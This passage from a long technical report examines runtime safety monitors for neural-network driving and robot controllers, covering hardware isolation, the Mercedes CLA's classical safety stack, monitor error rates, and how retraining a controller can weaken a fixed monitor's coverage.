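The monitor and the network also share a sensor, because the network steers from the same three lidar distances that the monitor uses. If the lidar overestimates the distance to a wall, both will be wrong. Nesti and colleagues consider this unlikely unless the sensor malfunctions or is deliberately deceived, and they recommend a separate check for sensor faults. The rover's camera only looks for a QR code at the end of the course, so the experiment doesn't show how to supervise a network that steers from images.

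The article describes only one ordinary run, one thrown box and one simulated attack, on a 20-metre course with two turns. The team recorded no missed faults or false stops, but there were too few runs to show how rare either would be.

### One chip, two cores or two chips

The hypervisor keeps the untrusted software away from the monitor's memory and devices, but the virtual machines still compete for shared parts of the chip. According to *SP-IMPact* (2025), these include the main memory, the connections to it and the last-level cache, a small, fast store that several cores use. A busy neural network can therefore slow down the monitor without accessing its data.

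Oliveira, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *H-MBR*, measured this on a chip from the same family as Pisa's. One virtual machine ran standard automotive test programs on one core while another wrote to memory without pause on the other three. The test programs took up to 2.3 times as long as they did alone. The hypervisor then limited how many times the second virtual machine could access memory in each short period, and paused any core that used up its share until the next period. With a strict enough limit, the slowdown disappeared. Enforcing the limit took up less than 1% of computing time when the periods lasted 10 microseconds or more. However, a strict limit also slows the restricted virtual machine. Neural networks use a lot of memory, so protecting the monitor this way can delay the network's answers.

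CLARE has similar protections. The pendulum's monitor would hardly need them, since its index takes 0.4 microseconds to compute and could take 2.3 times as long and still finish in under 1 microsecond. Such a slowdown would matter much more for a monitor that processes lidar data.

Engineers could also run the monitor on its own core, with no hypervisor in between. Pisa's chip has two smaller cores besides the four main ones, and driving computers often reserve a protected group of such cores, called a safety island. Or they could use a separate chip, as comma.ai does with the panda.

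| Monitor runs on | Added cost | Faults it may share with the network | Delay between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A virtual machine | No extra hardware, but a hypervisor to certify and configure | Power, clock, memory, and errors in the hypervisor | Up to 10 microseconds for over 99% of round trips in Pisa |
| A separate core | Space on the chip and separate software | Power and clock, often memory | Probably similar, if the cores share memory |
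| A separate chip | Another part, with wiring, power and space | Few, if it has its own power and clock | At least 0.6 milliseconds for the pendulum's data over a typical CAN bus |

The last delay assumes a bus that carries 500,000 bits per second. The pendulum's four state values would need two full messages, and the reply would need a shorter one. The worst round trip left only 24 microseconds before the deadline, so this delay would make the network miss it in the slowest cycles. The same delay would be negligible for the rover, which has a 100-millisecond cycle. An engineer using a separate chip for the pendulum would probably choose one of the faster links available.

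Nesti and colleagues prefer the hypervisor because separate computers need duplicate hardware, which does not suit small or battery-powered machines. The argument is weaker for cars, which already contain many ECUs, although adding a chip to millions of cars is still expensive. The hypervisor also takes engineering time to set up. On the rover, the team had to divide the network and USB ports between the virtual machines and needed several attempts to allocate the cores.

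Keeping the trusted side simple was also hard on the rover. The lidar and the motors relied on ready-made software that runs on Linux, so the team put a stripped-down Linux in the trusted virtual machine too, and gave that machine two cores instead of one. The team also used the same robotics software on both sides, and reports that it sometimes behaved unexpectedly. Biondi and colleagues had planned to run a certified real-time operating system in the trusted virtual machine. A small safety core could do without Linux only if someone wrote a simpler lidar driver for it.

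A hypervisor also can't protect against failures of the chip it runs on. If the power supply or the clock fails, the network, the monitor and the fallback controller can all stop together. The engine ECUs described earlier handle this with a small monitoring chip that sends test questions to the main processor. A carmaker could add such a chip beneath a hypervisor to cut the motor's power when the answers stop or are wrong.

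## Production driving computers with a rule-based checker beside the neural driver

The Pisa rover's fallback controller could only slow or stop the rover, which is enough in an empty corridor. A car in city traffic needs a fallback that can keep driving, because stopping suddenly in front of a bus is also dangerous. The Mercedes-Benz CLA has two complete driving programs. A neural network normally drives, while a rule-based program checks it and can supply its own plan. NVIDIA developed this software with Mercedes and makes the computer that runs it.

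Engineers call a complete driving program a stack. In its safety report, NVIDIA describes the older kind as modular, with separate components that detect and track objects, predict where they will go, and plan a path. An end-to-end stack replaces these components with one large model that turns sensor data into a trajectory, the series of positions the car should pass through next. As with openpilot's network, engineers have no intermediate step to inspect. In January 2026, NVIDIA announced that the CLA would use an end-to-end network for the core driving, alongside a "parallel classical safety stack".

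The system is Level 2, like openpilot, so the driver has to supervise it. Every CLA has 10 cameras, five radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors, according to Edmunds' *Mercedes' New AI-Powered Driving Assistant Could Change City Driving Forever*. In a San Francisco demonstration, both stacks ran on a single NVIDIA Orin chip without lidar, according to RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026). Mercedes uses this arrangement only in some markets. In China it works with the local company Momenta, according to heise online's *On the road in the Mercedes CLA with Level 2++*.

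### A small computer that checks the large one

The chip can fail whichever stack is driving. Arteris, a chip-technology vendor, says in its blog post *Achieving ASIL Compliance in Automotive AI Systems* that building an AI accelerator, the part that runs neural networks, to ASIL D would be extremely expensive. Chip makers instead add a safety island, a small part of the chip, developed to a higher ASIL, that checks the rest for faults.

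NVIDIA's *Functional Safety Island (FSI)* describes the safety island in the Orin chip. The island has its own clock crystal and power line, so it can keep running when the main clock fails. Its eight processor cores work in four pairs, and each pair compares results to catch calculation errors. Firewalls limit interference from the rest of the chip. Texas Instruments puts a similar island, with one such pair, in its Jacinto 7 chips.

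If a memory error corrupts some of the neural network's numbers and a detection circuit picks it up, the circuit reports the error to the island. The island then interrupts its own processors and raises a signal on a wire to an external safety microcontroller, a separate small chip. It also sends the microcontroller a message over a serial link.

Like the monitoring chip beside an engine ECU's processor, the external chip can still act if the whole main chip fails, including its safety island. NVIDIA's *Safety MCU*, which covers an industrial board with the same Orin chip, describes an always-on microcontroller that monitors voltages and temperatures and directly controls Orin's power and recovery pins. Such a microcontroller could shut down the entire driving computer. NVIDIA has not disclosed whether the one in the CLA can do the same, or what keeps the car under control after a shutdown.

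On the newer Thor chip, programs on the main processors can also report errors to the island, as NVIDIA's *Error Reporting* explains. An error handler on the island then filters these reports and passes only the critical ones to the microcontroller. NVIDIA supplies only a sample handler and leaves the real one to whoever integrates the system, which may be NVIDIA's own driving-software team, the carmaker or a supplier. The public documentation therefore doesn't specify which faults should stop the AI program. The island also sends the microcontroller regular status reports, and an integrator could treat a missing report as a watchdog timeout.

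NVIDIA counts more than 22,000 safety mechanisms on the robotics version of Thor. They detect hardware faults, so they do little to catch bad driving. If a network mistakes a white lorry for bright sky, the chip may still have done every multiplication correctly, and the safety island would then have no error to report.

### From the cameras to the brakes

Catching that kind of mistake is the classical stack's job. The clearest public picture of how it does this is a diagram in a product brief for Halos, NVIDIA's name for its whole collection of vehicle safety technology. NVIDIA (2025) does not say that the CLA follows the diagram exactly. If it does, a CLA approaching a delivery van that blocks its lane would work as follows:

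1. The cameras and radars feed both stacks.
2. The network proposes a trajectory that passes the van on the left.
3. The modular stack detects the van and an oncoming bus, predicts the bus's path, and plans to wait.
4. A block called "Safety Guardrails", which also takes account of anomalies and uncertainty, either approves the network's trajectory or selects the modular stack's plan as a fallback.
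5. The control software turns the selected plan into steering and braking commands for the actuators.

The kill switch in step 4 discards the network's plan but leaves the network running, much as the trusted side of the Pisa pendulum could discard a motor command.

NVIDIA's managers have described the choice between the neural and classical stacks in different ways. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, said in January 2026 that a "policy and safety evaluator" falls back to the simpler classical stack when confidence is low, TechInformed reported. According to RoboHorizon, vice president Sarah Tariq said the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the network's. Tech Newsday's *Nvidia demonstrates hands-free driving system in Mercedes test ride*, which cites NVIDIA's Xinzhou Wu, describes the classical stack as a way to verify that the car follows the rules of the road.

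These descriptions could all be true of one system, but the mechanisms they describe would handle the bus differently. A switch based on confidence does nothing if the network is confident and wrong. If the car scores both paths for safety and comfort, the result depends on how it weights the two and which stack's perception data it uses. A rule against pulling out into oncoming traffic would block the manoeuvre however confident the network was, provided that the classical stack had detected the bus.

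The rules are also undisclosed. For robotaxis, NVIDIA describes "deterministic, rule-based functions" that include automatic emergency braking, but gives no minimum gap, braking limit or time to collision. comma.ai publishes both its limits and the code that enforces them, so anyone can work out what the panda would let through, which nobody outside NVIDIA and its partners can do for the CLA.

NVIDIA hasn't said how long the switch between plans takes, so an outsider can't compare it with a fault-tolerant time interval. It also hasn't said where the evaluator runs or how ASIL decomposition divides the safety requirement between the two stacks. According to Arteris, most current designs use an ASIL D island to validate the AI program's output. Orin's island could plausibly compare two short trajectories. It probably couldn't run the classical stack's perception, because its 3 MB of shared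 memory would hold only half of an uncompressed two-megapixel colour image. The perception almost certainly runs on the same main processors as the neural network.

### Correcting a plan that would break the law

Academic researchers disclose much more about the rules in their prototypes. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes a checker for Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. The checker intercepts each planned trajectory before it reaches the control software, compares it with Chinese traffic law, and edits it if the car would come too close to a violation.

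REDriver expresses traffic laws in signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about how values change over time. It scores each plan against each rule. If the speed limit is 90 km/h and the plan peaks at 85, the score is 5. A score of zero or less counts as a violation. REDriver intervenes when a score falls below a threshold, which leaves a margin for wrong predictions about other road users.

In one of the paper's examples, a car approaches a traffic light that is about to turn red. The rule applies within 2 metres of the stop line, so the score is the distance to the line minus 2. The plan puts the car 19.17 metres from the line after four seconds and 8.15 metres after six, giving scores of 17.17 and 6.15. With a threshold of 10, the six-second point is the earliest one that needs correcting. REDriver calculates how strongly each value affects the score (the gradient, here 0.5 for the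 distance) and works out the change:

change = (threshold − score) / gradient = (10 − 6.15) / 0.5 = 7.7 metres

It moves the planned position back by 7.7 metres and leaves the other points alone. If the car followed the new plan exactly, it would cover about 3 metres in the two seconds before the edited point and almost 17 in the two seconds after it, and would still end up past the line. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their edits ignore how position and speed depend on each other, because accounting for this would amount to rebuilding the planner. However, Apollo keeps producing new plans, and REDriver can correct each one.

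The team tested REDriver in a simulator, on situations already known to make Apollo break the law. It enforced seven of 14 rules in more than half of the runs. The simulator couldn't support the other seven; its cars had no working fog lights, for instance. The team then ran three traffic-light scenarios 100 times at each of 13 thresholds, from 0 to 1.2.

| Scenario | Lawful runs, Apollo alone | Lawful runs, best threshold | Lawful runs, threshold of 1.2 |
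|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined junction | 40 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
| Single-direction junction | 18 of 100 | 96 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| T-junction | 45 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 39 of 100 |

High thresholds did badly because many lawful plans score exactly 1. At the single-direction junction, raising the threshold from 0.9 to 1.0 increased the share of plans that REDriver edited from under 4% to over 42%, and lawful runs fell from 96 to 35. The best threshold differed between scenarios, but a real car would have to use one chosen in advance, so the best results somewhat overstate how well REDriver would do on the road.

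At the first two junctions in the table, Apollo mostly failed by being too cautious. It stopped at green lights when it had room to go, and REDriver made it drive on. Unlike the watchdogs in the earlier cases, REDriver can make a vehicle move forward, so it has to detect correctly whether the junction is clear. At the T-junction, heavy traffic sometimes triggered Apollo's own stop command, which takes priority over any trajectory. That priority is sensible, but it lowered the score and meant that REDriver made little difference there.

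Checking a plan took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12. The team used desktop computers, so a car's processor may be slower, but the check takes little time compared with the planning.

### Checking the command after the plan

A good plan can still become a bad command if the control software fails or a message arrives late or twice. *REDriver* addresses only part of this problem, with a second check on simple commands such as lights. *AI-Enabled Low-Level Signal Anomaly Detection in Virtualized Electronic Architectures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by researchers in Tallinn, proposes an observer between the controller and the actuators of a driverless shuttle, isolated from the main controller by virtualisation. The observer could reject a command and keep the last safe one, modify the command to fit within limits, or replace it with one from a fallback controller.

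The observer combines two scores. A neural network rates how unusual the recent commands look, and fixed rules rate violations such as braking and accelerating at once or turning the wheel too fast:

combined score = α × network score + (1 − α) × rule score

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Combining the scores this way is questionable because a low score from the network can offset a broken rule. Suppose a clear violation scores 0.9 under the rules and 0.2 from the network, and the alarm threshold is 0.5. With α at 0.5, the combined score is 0.55 and the observer raises the alarm, but with α at 0.8, the score is 0.34 and the command goes through. A safety monitor designed along the lines of ISO 26262 would more likely treat the broken rule as decisive.

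The Tallinn team tested only the neural network. It simulated 400 overtaking manoeuvres in which the shuttle sometimes lost track of its own position, trained the network on 320, and kept the other 80 for validation. The network received the steering and throttle commands and how fast they were changing, and labelled each frame as normal, a warning (a position error above 1 metre) or an error (above 1.5 metres).

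The network found 98.63% of the error frames, with a false-alarm rate of 0.032%. The average delay for detected errors was 0.036 seconds, less than one frame. But the error frames came from only seven main episodes. The network detected all seven, though a stricter count split them into nine, of which it missed two short ones. It also caught only two of the 14 warning frames, so it gave little advance notice. At 20 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.032% would mean about 23 false frames in an hour of driving, perhaps clustered in a few events.

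The team did not test rejecting, modifying or overriding commands, and says it still has to study how such interventions would affect a moving vehicle's stability. For example, holding the last steering command in a bend could be more dangerous than the original fault.

### When both stacks miss the same lorry

A checker can't apply a rule against hitting the lorry ahead without data showing that the lorry is there. The engine's torque check can use the pedal as its reference, but a driving rule needs information about what is on the road.

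REDriver gets its information about the car's surroundings from Apollo, and Sun and colleagues assume that the sensor data are accurate. If Apollo misses a pedestrian, a plan to drive over the crossing can satisfy every traffic law that REDriver checks. The Tallinn observer depends less on perception because it checks the commands, but it can still pass a smooth, consistent command that steers the car into a lorry.

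A classical stack may share the weakness even if its planning rules contain no AI. In its safety report, NVIDIA says the modular generation of driving software relies on several deep neural networks for perception. NVIDIA has not disclosed how much of the CLA's classical perception is learned, or whether the two stacks share any networks or training data.

A checker reduces risk much less when it makes the same errors as the network it checks. Suppose the end-to-end network misses one lorry in 10,000 and the classical stack misses one in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both miss the same lorry once in 10 million. If low sun causes most of the misses, the classical stack might also miss half of the lorries that the network misses. Both would then miss one lorry in 20,000, which is half the network's own miss rate.

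NVIDIA replies that the stacks are diverse from the sensors onward. Its head of automotive, Ali Kani, claims redundancy across "sensing, planning and execution" in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*. The rule-based guardrails in NVIDIA's robotaxi software include their own perception function, and *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes the checks on the company's newer driving model, Alpamayo, as independent. The CLA's radars help because glare doesn't affect them. The car's human driver is also a separate observer, but only while watching the road.

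The companies add more hardware to cars meant to drive themselves. Mercedes' new S-Class will have lidar and redundant computers as well as the two stacks, according to IT-Online's *At 140 years old, Mercedes-Benz unveils Nvidia-powered S-Class* (2026). This answers the objection better, because lidar measures distance directly and a white lorry against a bright sky still reflects the laser. It helps most if the checker processes the lidar data separately, as in the design that Bansal and colleagues build on. If a single network merges all the sensor data before either stack uses it, an error in that network still reaches both.

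Kani also points to outside assessments. The testing company TÜV SÜD found that version 6.0 of NVIDIA's operating system conforms to ASIL D, and TÜV Rheinland assessed the driving software against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronics. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, named the CLA its best performer of 2025, in ratings that cover emergency braking and lane keeping. These assessments are evidence about the computer platform and standard emergencies, but they do not show what happens when the network and the classical stack disagree at an ordinary junction.

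Mercedes and NVIDIA extended their partnership on 16 October 2026, again with Halos as a parallel safety layer. Market Business News pointed out in *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving* that the announcement contained no independent safety results. Neither company has released the most useful number, which would be how often the classical stack also misses an object that the network has missed.

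## How often monitors miss faults or stop the car needlessly

Researchers have measured the error rates of monitors on simpler systems than the Mercedes CLA. In one 2022 simulation, a monitor for an emergency brake removed most of the false detections but also rejected thousands of correct ones. In another simulation from that year, further training made a driving network crash less often on its own but more often with the monitor, because the monitor could prevent fewer of the remaining crashes.

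### A monitor for an emergency brake

SMIRK is a research prototype of automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published its code and the full argument for its safety. It runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real car. It works as follows:

1. A radar reports an object that the car will hit in less than 4 seconds.
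2. A neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If the network finds one, a monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. Simple rules reject impossible cases, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. The car brakes at full power.

The monitor in step 3 guards against "ghost braking", or braking hard for something that isn't a person. The developers judged that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but cannot counteract ghost braking. The monitor acts only after the network has reported a pedestrian, so it cannot help when the network misses one.

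When the monitor misses a fault, the car brakes for a traffic cone, but when it blocks a correct detection (a false stop), the car does not brake for a real person.

The monitor is itself a neural network, of a type called an autoencoder. It compresses the image to 1,024 numbers, about 3% of its original size, and then rebuilds the image from them. Borg and colleagues trained it on SMIRK's own training images, so it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the average squared difference between the two versions:

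score = average of (original pixel − rebuilt pixel)²

The monitor rejects an image that scores above 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, a score of 0.004 corresponds to a typical error of about 6% of the range.

The team first gave the autoencoder the whole image. That worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone on the road made too little difference to the score. The team now gives the monitor only the area around the detected object. The monitor also confused cylinders with people at close range, probably because the training data contained few close-ups, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

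### Nine correct detections lost for each false one

Borg and colleagues generated all their images in the simulator, with eight models of pedestrian and five geometric shapes as the objects to reject. They trained the networks on three of the pedestrians and the cylinder and kept the others for two rounds of testing. Engineers who had not worked on the networks ran the second round, which used a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid. These are the results for objects within 80 metres:

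| Test | Images | False detections, without and with the monitor | Missed pedestrians, without and with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own test | 105,588 | 444 → 13 | 173 → 193 |
| Independent test | 158,066 | 330 → 23 | 210 → 2,972 |

In the developers' own test, the monitor seemed to have almost no drawbacks. In the independent test, it removed 307 false detections but also rejected 2,762 correct ones, about nine for each false one removed. All the wrongly rejected pedestrians were within 50 metres, a distance the car covers in about 2.6 seconds at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h.

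The construction worker accounts for 92% of these rejections. Without the monitor, the network missed him in only 54 of about 67,600 images, but with the monitor that number rose to 2,600. His clothes were probably unfamiliar to the autoencoder, because none of the three pedestrians in the training data was a road worker.

About half of the 330 false detections were pyramids. Most of the others were real children whom the network had outlined badly, so braking for them would have been correct. The monitor rejected every geometric shape.

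SMIRK missed 3.2% of pedestrians within 50 metres with the monitor and 0.18% without it. It still met its targets, which allowed it to miss up to 7%, so a system can meet its requirements even when its monitor causes many more misses.

The team then tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a geometric shape, and repeated them with slightly altered numbers. In the original 25, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity for every pedestrian but still hit two who had started only 15 to 20 metres in front of the car. It never braked for a shape. This is weak evidence about ghost braking, because a system that wrongly braked for one object in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing 13 independent tests. The tests also took place in clear daylight on a road that was empty apart from the test object, and the shapes did not represent things found on real roads,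 such as animals and blown plastic bags.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a 2025 survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, reports that most monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs miss many of the network's actual mistakes and raise many false alarms. The survey adds that two networks trained on the same data may learn different features, so an autoencoder may flag an image as unfamiliar even though the network it monitors handles it correctly.

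Henriksson and colleagues had already found the opposite problem in 2019. They tested a monitor that used a network's own confidence as its score, and the network misclassified some of the images with the highest confidence scores.

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) found that a check for unfamiliar images can help very little. They started with a network that found 64.3% of the people in a set of everyday photographs. They then added standard monitors for unfamiliar images, each set to reject 5% of the photographs in which the network had found everyone. With three of these monitors, the network found between 65.1% and 65.5% of the people in the photographs each monitor accepted.

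The team then trained a monitor on examples of the network's failures. The monitor compares the network's internal values with those of a large general-purpose vision network and treats a mismatch as a warning. With this monitor, the share of people found in the accepted photographs rose to 84.5%, but it fell to 71.4% for images with rain, snow or fog and averaged 34.2% across six kinds of unusual image, most of them drawings or artworks. The monitor also depends on a large network, so engineers can't verify it the way they verify a torque limit.

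It is also hard for a monitor to catch objects that a lidar detector has missed. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built a monitor that watches the internal values of a lidar detector over four successive scans. They tested it on 6,019 scans from recorded drives. In 918 of these, the detector had missed at least one road user in a strip 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car.

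When set to catch 90% of the 918 scans with a missed road user, the monitor also raised a false alarm on 64% of the others, or about 3,300 false alarms for about 830 correct ones. When set to catch half, it raised about 1,200 false alarms and overlooked the other 459 scans. Such a monitor is too unreliable to be allowed to stop the car, and Yatbaz and colleagues present it as a low-cost warning signal, not as a safety mechanism in its own right. Their main result is that using four scans works slightly better than using one. At a 95% catch rate, the false alarm rate fell from 82% to 76%.

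The detector's own confidence was worse than guessing, probably because crowded scenes contain both more objects that are easy to detect and more that the detector misses.

*Connected Dependability Cage* includes a check for disagreement between different perception models, and this check may prove more useful. The paper assesses its two monitors separately and only qualitatively, and does not yet validate the switch to the fallback controller.

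### From errors per image to stops per hour

An error rate that looks small for one image can be far too high for an hour of driving. SMIRK's developers allowed false detections in 0.1% of images, and SMIRK processes at least 10 images a second. Suppose a monitor with that error rate checks every image and can stop the car:

10 images × 3,600 seconds × 0.001 = 36 false alarms an hour

SMIRK would raise fewer false alarms than a monitor that runs continuously, because it uses the camera only when the radar signals an imminent collision. At the 5% setting that Zimmermann and colleagues used, a continuous monitor would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour.

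A common remedy is to act only after several alarms in a row. If errors on successive images were independent, the chance of five false alarms in a row would be 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵, and the car would stop needlessly about once in 3 million years. Waiting for five alarms takes half a second, in which a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) travels 15 metres. That delay alone is longer than the 200 milliseconds that BMW's engineers allowed for activating a fallback.

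But errors on successive images are not independent. A reflection on a wet road that looks like an obstacle in one image will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. If r is the chance that a false alarm on one image is followed by another on the next, the 36 false alarms form 36 × (1 − r) separate runs, and a run reaches five images with probability r⁴.

| Chance that the next image also gives a false alarm | Runs of false alarms per hour | Runs that reach five images |
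|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 36 | One in about 3 million years |
| 50% | 18 | 1.1 an hour |
| 80% | 7.2 | 2.9 an hour |
| 95% | 1.8 | 1.5 an hour |

At 80%, the five-image rule reduces needless stops from about seven an hour to about three, a modest improvement for 15 metres of travel.

Errors clustered strongly in SMIRK's data. Without the monitor, its network missed 210 of about 152,000 images of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, about 0.002% of five-image sequences would contain two or more. Borg and colleagues found 0.13%, about 70 times as many. These are missed pedestrians, not false alarms, but both kinds of error depend on a scene that changes little between images.

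SMIRK's monitor applies the reverse of the five-image rule. Once it has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it whatever later images show. This prevents ghost braking for a cone that looks like a person in one image out of ten. But a single wrong rejection can keep SMIRK from braking for a real pedestrian.

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a more flexible statistical method than counting alarms in a row. It keeps a running total of suspicious evidence and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold, so one very suspicious image counts for more than several borderline ones. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies it to software that predicts where other road users will go. The false-alarm rate stayed stable even when the method had no information about what a fault would look like, but detection then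 took 12.4 steps on average instead of 8.2. At 10 steps a second and 30 m/s, the car travels about 13 metres further before the fault is detected.

Engineers can also make a monitor less sensitive, as the Pisa team did by narrowing the rover's side zones, but the monitor then misses more faults.

### A safer controller in a less safe car

Each error rate so far applies to one monitor paired with one network. Carmakers keep retraining their networks, which can change the monitor's error rate even if the monitor stays the same.

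Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) demonstrated this in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car through a town at up to 50 km/h and saved it at five stages of training (C1 to C5). The safety monitor, a separate program without machine learning, used lidar to track objects ahead and triggered emergency braking when the car came too close to stop safely. The network used different sensors, so this failure, unlike the one that could defeat the battery monitor, did not come from a shared sensor.

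Each version drove the same 2,400 trips, first without the monitor, until the car crashed or arrived. Each trip was then replayed with the monitor, which could brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes it prevented. The comparison is exact because the car meets the same hazard both times.

The table compares C2 and C5, the two best versions, in four levels of traffic. The crash rates are per kilometre.

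| Pedestrians and vehicles in the town | Crashes without the monitor, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes with the monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 15 | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| 60 and 15 | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| 30 and 30 | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| 60 and 30 | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

In every row, the extra training made the network safer on its own but made the car with the monitor less safe. In the worst case, with 30 pedestrians and 30 vehicles, C5 without the monitor crashed 26% less often than C2, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. The monitor still made every version safer, and the car was safer with C5 than with C1, the least trained network.

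The cause is clear from a simple formula:

dangerous-event rate = controller error rate × share of errors the monitor misses

If a controller makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses 1% of these errors, the car has dangerous events at a rate of 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per hour. Suppose engineers then retrain the controller and cut its errors fivefold, to 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but the monitor now misses 10% of the remaining errors. The rate of dangerous events becomes 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, twice as high as before.

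The formula is correct for any one version, but it is a mistake to measure the monitor's share on the old controller and reuse it for the new one. In this example, that would give 2 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the correct value. When Terrosi and colleagues combined C5's crash rate with C2's coverage, the result was 39% below the car's real crash rate.

The share of a controller's errors that the monitor misses changes with training because training doesn't remove all types of error evenly. Suppose a controller gets into 100 dangerous situations in a million kilometres. In 80 of them it approaches a stopped car in plain view, and the monitor misses 10% of these. In the other 20, someone steps out from behind a parked van, and the monitor misses 80%. The misses cause 8 + 16 = 24 crashes. If training cuts the stopped-car situations from 80 to 10 and doesn't change the number of van situations, the monitor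 misses 57% of the dangerous situations instead of 24%, but the car is safer because crashes fall to 17.

The car becomes less safe only if some of the situations that the monitor handles badly become more frequent or more difficult. If the retrained controller also drives faster past parked vans and gets into trouble there 30 times instead of 20, the car crashes 24 times there and once elsewhere. That is one more crash than before, although the controller makes 60% fewer errors. Terrosi and colleagues did not break down their crashes by situation, so it is unknown which situations became more frequent with C5.

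Even the best combination in the simulation crashed about once in 8 kilometres, so the results are a poor guide to how often a mature car would have this problem. Terrosi and colleagues present them as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of its size. They never let a false alarm brake the car. The monitor raised false alarms on 0.4% to 1% of harmless steps, or 144 to 360 an hour at 10 steps a second. Braking that often could cause rear-end collisions, which the simulation leaves out.

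*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) describes the same mechanism in robotics. In its example, a robot arm learns to place a cube in a tray, and a fixed AI model judges from images whether it succeeded. Training may remove many of the failures in which the cube hovers high above the tray but leave those in which it hovers just above. The AI model then sees fewer failures, but they are harder to recognise.

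### Should the monitor's alarms go into training?

Carmakers can retrain the controller on the cases a monitor flags. Ferreira and colleagues expect this to make a system safer in the long run. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether it would also further reduce the monitor's coverage, because the controller would learn to avoid the errors the monitor can catch, but they did not test this.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper about advanced AI in general, also addresses this question. It recommends that monitoring ideally be independent of training methods, since a monitor is mainly meant to catch the failures that training did not remove. It acknowledges that optimisation during development could make a monitor less useful, but expects the effect to be minor and the safety benefit to outweigh it. This may be right for most updates. But in the City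 simulation, coverage fell even though the monitor's alarms played no part in the training, so a carmaker can't assume the effect is small without measuring it.

A monitor can also keep learning while in use. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes monitors for robots whose models turn images and instructions into movement. Before the robot's task changed, a fixed monitor did better than one that kept learning. After the change, the fixed monitor predicted which attempts would fail at close to chance level. The learning monitor was no better in the first 10 attempts after the change, but was clearly ahead by attempts 21 to 30.

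Learning from errors suits a robot that can drop a few cubes without serious consequences. A car's monitor would have to learn from dangerous errors on the road, and engineers would have to verify it again each time it changed.

### What a test has to show

A carmaker that wants to rely on a monitor in its safety argument should test the monitor on errors made by the network it will supervise. SMIRK's developers tested how well their monitor rejected cubes and pyramids, not how well it caught the mistakes a network makes in traffic. Their independent test with new pedestrians was the most informative because it revealed a drawback that the first test had not.

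The test also has to cover the whole car, with the fallback controller switched on. Ferreira and colleagues cite work in which simulated drives exposed safety violations that tests on recorded data had missed. Testers have to weigh the crashes that the monitor or its fallback causes against those it prevents.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures. Safety gain is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it, residual hazard is the danger that remains despite the monitor, and availability cost is the useful operation lost to its interventions. In the City simulation's worst case, the monitor prevented about 0.52 crashes per kilometre with C2 and 0.31 with C5, leaving 0.17 and 0.20 respectively. The availability cost is unknown because the false alarms never stopped the car.

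The number of tests matters as much as their design. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of dangerous errors, engineers need to see it catch about 300 in a row. A controller that makes one dangerous error in 10,000 hours would take about 3 million hours of driving to make that many. A better controller would take longer, about 15 million hours after the fivefold improvement in the example.

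Simulators can produce dangerous situations much faster, but their mix has to match what the current controller gets into on the road. A test set full of stopped cars would make the monitor in the example look excellent, even though most of the remaining crashes would involve parked vans. Reporting results separately for each kind of situation would reveal this.

After every update to the model, engineers have to repeat the test on the controller and monitor together. Terrosi and colleagues acknowledge that this is much more work than assessing the two separately, but their results rule out any safe shortcut for a monitor that has to recognise dangerous situations.

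A fixed limit on commands, like the panda's, needs less retesting because a model update can't weaken it. But errors within the limit still need a new test, because an update can change how often they occur and how easily the driver notices them.

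## Driverless cars, where stopping the program is not enough

When the panda blocks a command from openpilot, the driver takes over. Caroline, a Volkswagen Passat that a team at the Technical University of Braunschweig converted to drive itself, had no driver. In 2007 it was one of 11 finalists from 89 entries in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US military research agency's contest for autonomous vehicles in mock city traffic.

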